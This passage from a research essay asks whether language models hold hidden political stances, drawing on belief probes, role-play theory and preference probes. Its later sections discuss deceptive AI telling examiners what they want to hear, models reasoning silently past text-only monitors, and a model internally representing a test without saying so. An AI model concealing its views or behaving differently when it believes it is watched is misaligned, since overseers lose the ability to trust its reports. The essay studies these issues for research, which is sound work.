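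None of the questions was political, but the method could be adapted by assigning each issue a hidden lean and checking whether that lean predicts a model's survey answers, essays and votes on bills. Existing results suggest that political answers would be less consistent across formats, since in *Whose Side Are You On?* even Gemma-3-12B's stable multiple-choice answers often differed from its written replies. However, Gemma-3-12B is fairly small, and Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rises with capability.

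### A stance as an inner state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside the model because its behaviour offers too little evidence, partly because nobody can pay a model to bet honestly. Researchers can, however, read and edit every activation. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour is more informative than Herrmann and Levinstein claim. Still, the conditions they propose are useful for judging any probe, and a representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

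| Condition | What it requires | How political directions do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The reading is mostly right where the model should know the truth | Contested questions have no agreed answer to check against |
| Coherence | A claim and its negation get opposite readings, and a paraphrase gets the same one | Sadiekh and colleagues tested negation on harmful statements, but there seems to be no such test for policies |
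| Uniformity | The same decoding works across subjects | The American direction in Llama 2 ranked parties well in some countries and backwards in others |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Steering changes text, mostly with very large pushes |

Accuracy is hardest to assess for political claims. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from any test set, because experts dispute them. Whether the minimum wage *should* rise is harder still, because the answer depends partly on values. Tam's AUC of 0.935 doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how well the probe identifies who posted a tweet.

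A researcher could partly get round this by finding a direction for truth using settled facts, checking that it works across many subjects, and then applying it to factual claims that matter in politics, such as whether a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment. This might show whether the model represents such a claim as true, but not whether it favours the policy. Even that requires the direction to be the same across different kinds of statement, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that it can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities.

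Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself to show that a probe detects what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A coherent probe could be tracking a property other than truth, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence, because some other properties are about as coherent as truth.

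The political counterpart would be the property "a typical liberal would agree with this". It usually reverses when a statement is negated, stays the same when the statement is paraphrased, and applies to almost any issue. A direction that tracks this property could therefore meet the coherence and uniformity conditions without representing the model's own stance. The use condition could distinguish the property from the stance, but only if researchers test whether the model relies on the direction when it answers for itself, and not just when it writes as a liberal.

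That condition also limits how hidden an opinion can be. Herrmann and Levinstein, like people who define beliefs by behaviour, wouldn't count a representation as a belief if it never affected any output. To identify a hidden opinion, they would need to see a lean that guides some of the model's outputs but conflicts with another.

### Playing characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the underlying model has no beliefs of its own, and so no hidden opinion or "true authentic voice" to uncover. They describe a chatbot as playing a character, or more exactly as keeping many possible characters open and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

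The main illustration is the game of twenty questions. When a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it, the chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without settling on an object at the start. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers just as well.

Tam's base model behaves much like this with politics. It produced completions calling Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people", abortion access "a right, not a privilege", and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. Few Americans hold all three views, so the completions look more like the openings of three different web pages than one person's opinions.

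Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and tuning makes a model play one character, the helpful assistant, much more consistently. They could accept that this assistant has fairly stable politics and still deny that another opinion lies behind it. A political lean that stayed the same in both activations and choices, whatever character the model played, would count against their view.

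A researcher could adapt the game by asking a model to settle silently on a position on the minimum wage, answer ten yes-or-no questions about it and then state the position. If regenerating only the last reply produced positions from across the spectrum, the model hadn't settled on one. However, Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could record its choice in a hidden monologue, which models that reason in writing before they answer can do. Smolin and Wilder let models reason, split the run into separate continuations and compared the beliefs in each. Beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so they sometimes belonged more to a particular run than to the model as a whole.

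### Probing what a model prefers

Most political probes learn from other people's labels. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a report from the MATS research programme, trains on the model's own choices instead. Its author gave Gemma-3-27B pairs drawn from 10,000 tasks, including maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests, and let it choose which to complete. Each task then received a value *μ* such that

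Pr(A over B) = Φ(*μ*_A − *μ*_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A task with a value 0.5 above another's wins about 69% of the time. The values were stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between repeated runs.

A ridge probe then predicted these values from the activations for each task presented alone. On new tasks, its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the values, and it picked the preferred task of a pair 77% of the time. On topics left out of training, the correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.35 for a baseline that used a separate model's summary of the task's text. The base model's activations gave a correlation of 0.63.

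The report distinguishes between descriptive and evaluative probes. A descriptive probe might recognise that a task is maths, which predicts the model's preference only because the model tends to favour maths. An evaluative probe tracks how much the model favours the task, so its score should change when the preference does. To test this, the author added instructions such as "You hate cheese" and measured the change in both the model's choices and the probe's scores. On tasks about the subject named in the instruction, the two changes had a correlation of 0.95.

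Personas were a harder test, because their preferences were mostly implied. The probe had learned only from the model's default choices.

| Persona | Correlation between probe scores and the persona's preferences |
|---|---|
| Practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| Lover of beauty who hates maths | 0.73 |
| Villain | 0.38 |
| Sadist | −0.16 |

The sadist strongly preferred harmful requests, a reversal that the default probe failed to track. A probe trained on the villain's choices did much better on the sadist, at 0.68. The default probe probably captures both preference and some descriptive property of the task, such as whether it is harmless.

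Steering had a modest effect. Adding the direction at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's shifted choices by about 17% on pairs where the model was undecided. Random directions had almost no effect. Steering also raised the model's stated ratings of tasks but made no clear difference to its answers to open-ended questions such as "how do you feel?"

These results fit the role-play view better than the idea that the model has a hidden opinion. When the model plays someone with different tastes, the score usually changes along with its choices, and no separate, fixed preference remains visible. The author considers a similar reading, in which the model represents what the character it is playing values.

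Researchers could apply the method to politics by training the probe on choices between policy proposals. They could then have the model play different personas to test whether the probe tracks preference or only the content of the proposals. A probe that only recognises left-wing proposals would give a $15 minimum wage the same score whether the model was playing a Democrat or a Republican, while one that tracks preference would score it higher for the Democrat.

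A hidden opinion is hard to identify when a model declines to choose. In a replication with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the model refused about 35% of harmful tasks, and these refusals probably distorted the values for those tasks. The existing task probe could instead score matched requests, such as a speech for a higher minimum wage and a speech against it. If the left-wing speech scored higher on nearly every issue, although the model wrote both when asked, that would be a good candidate for an unstated preference. But the preference might be about the writing tasks rather than the policies.

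### When a difference counts as concealment

Even if a model had a political stance of its own, it wouldn't necessarily be hiding that stance when its output didn't show it. A civil servant who votes Labour and writes a balanced briefing on wages isn't hiding anything, because the briefing isn't about the writer's own views. The same is true of a model that writes a summary or an essay setting out both sides. But a model that replies "I have no political views" is making a claim about itself, which could be false.

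A model with a single stance can also give different outputs when one prompt requires a stronger stance than another. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, each prompt has its own tipping point, where logit(*z*) = −*a*/*b*. Suppose a model's support for a higher minimum wage is 0.7. A survey question with a tipping point of 0.5 would usually get "support", while an essay prompt with a tipping point of 0.9 would usually get a balanced essay.

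Deception is harder to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether a model deceives strategically or by reflex depends on what it believes, and that its beliefs change easily with the context. Models also tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, so a model that is told it secretly favours one party but must seem neutral may only be acting out the concealment.

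A better test would remove the model's reason to hide an opinion and see which way its answers move. A researcher could record internal scores on 40 issues, some left and some right of a well-chosen zero point, and then compare the model's answers in an apparent audit with its answers in an ordinary conversation. If nothing is hidden, the answers that change should move towards the internal score about half the time. If all 40 changed independently, 27 or more would move that way by chance in about 2% of experiments. The researcher would also have to keep the apparent user's politics the same in both settings, because models also adapt their answers to those.

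### What developers say about reading activations

Internal scores are appealing partly because a sophisticated deceptive AI could say whatever its examiners want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* sets out this argument but rejects the conclusion that only interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards. Its author, who used to hold that view, worries that it is an "isolated demand for rigor" that holds other methods to a standard interpretability doesn't have to meet.

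Developers now expect to read less from a model's internals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors based on activations, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

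Researchers using one of Anthropic's tools have found something close to a hidden belief. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

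Test awareness is easier to check than a political opinion, because a model either is or isn't in a test, and researchers can add or remove clues that it is in one. The same tool picks up traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model can infer from the conversation. If the tool produced a description such as "favours a higher minimum wage", researchers would still have to vary the user and the text to find out whose view it was.
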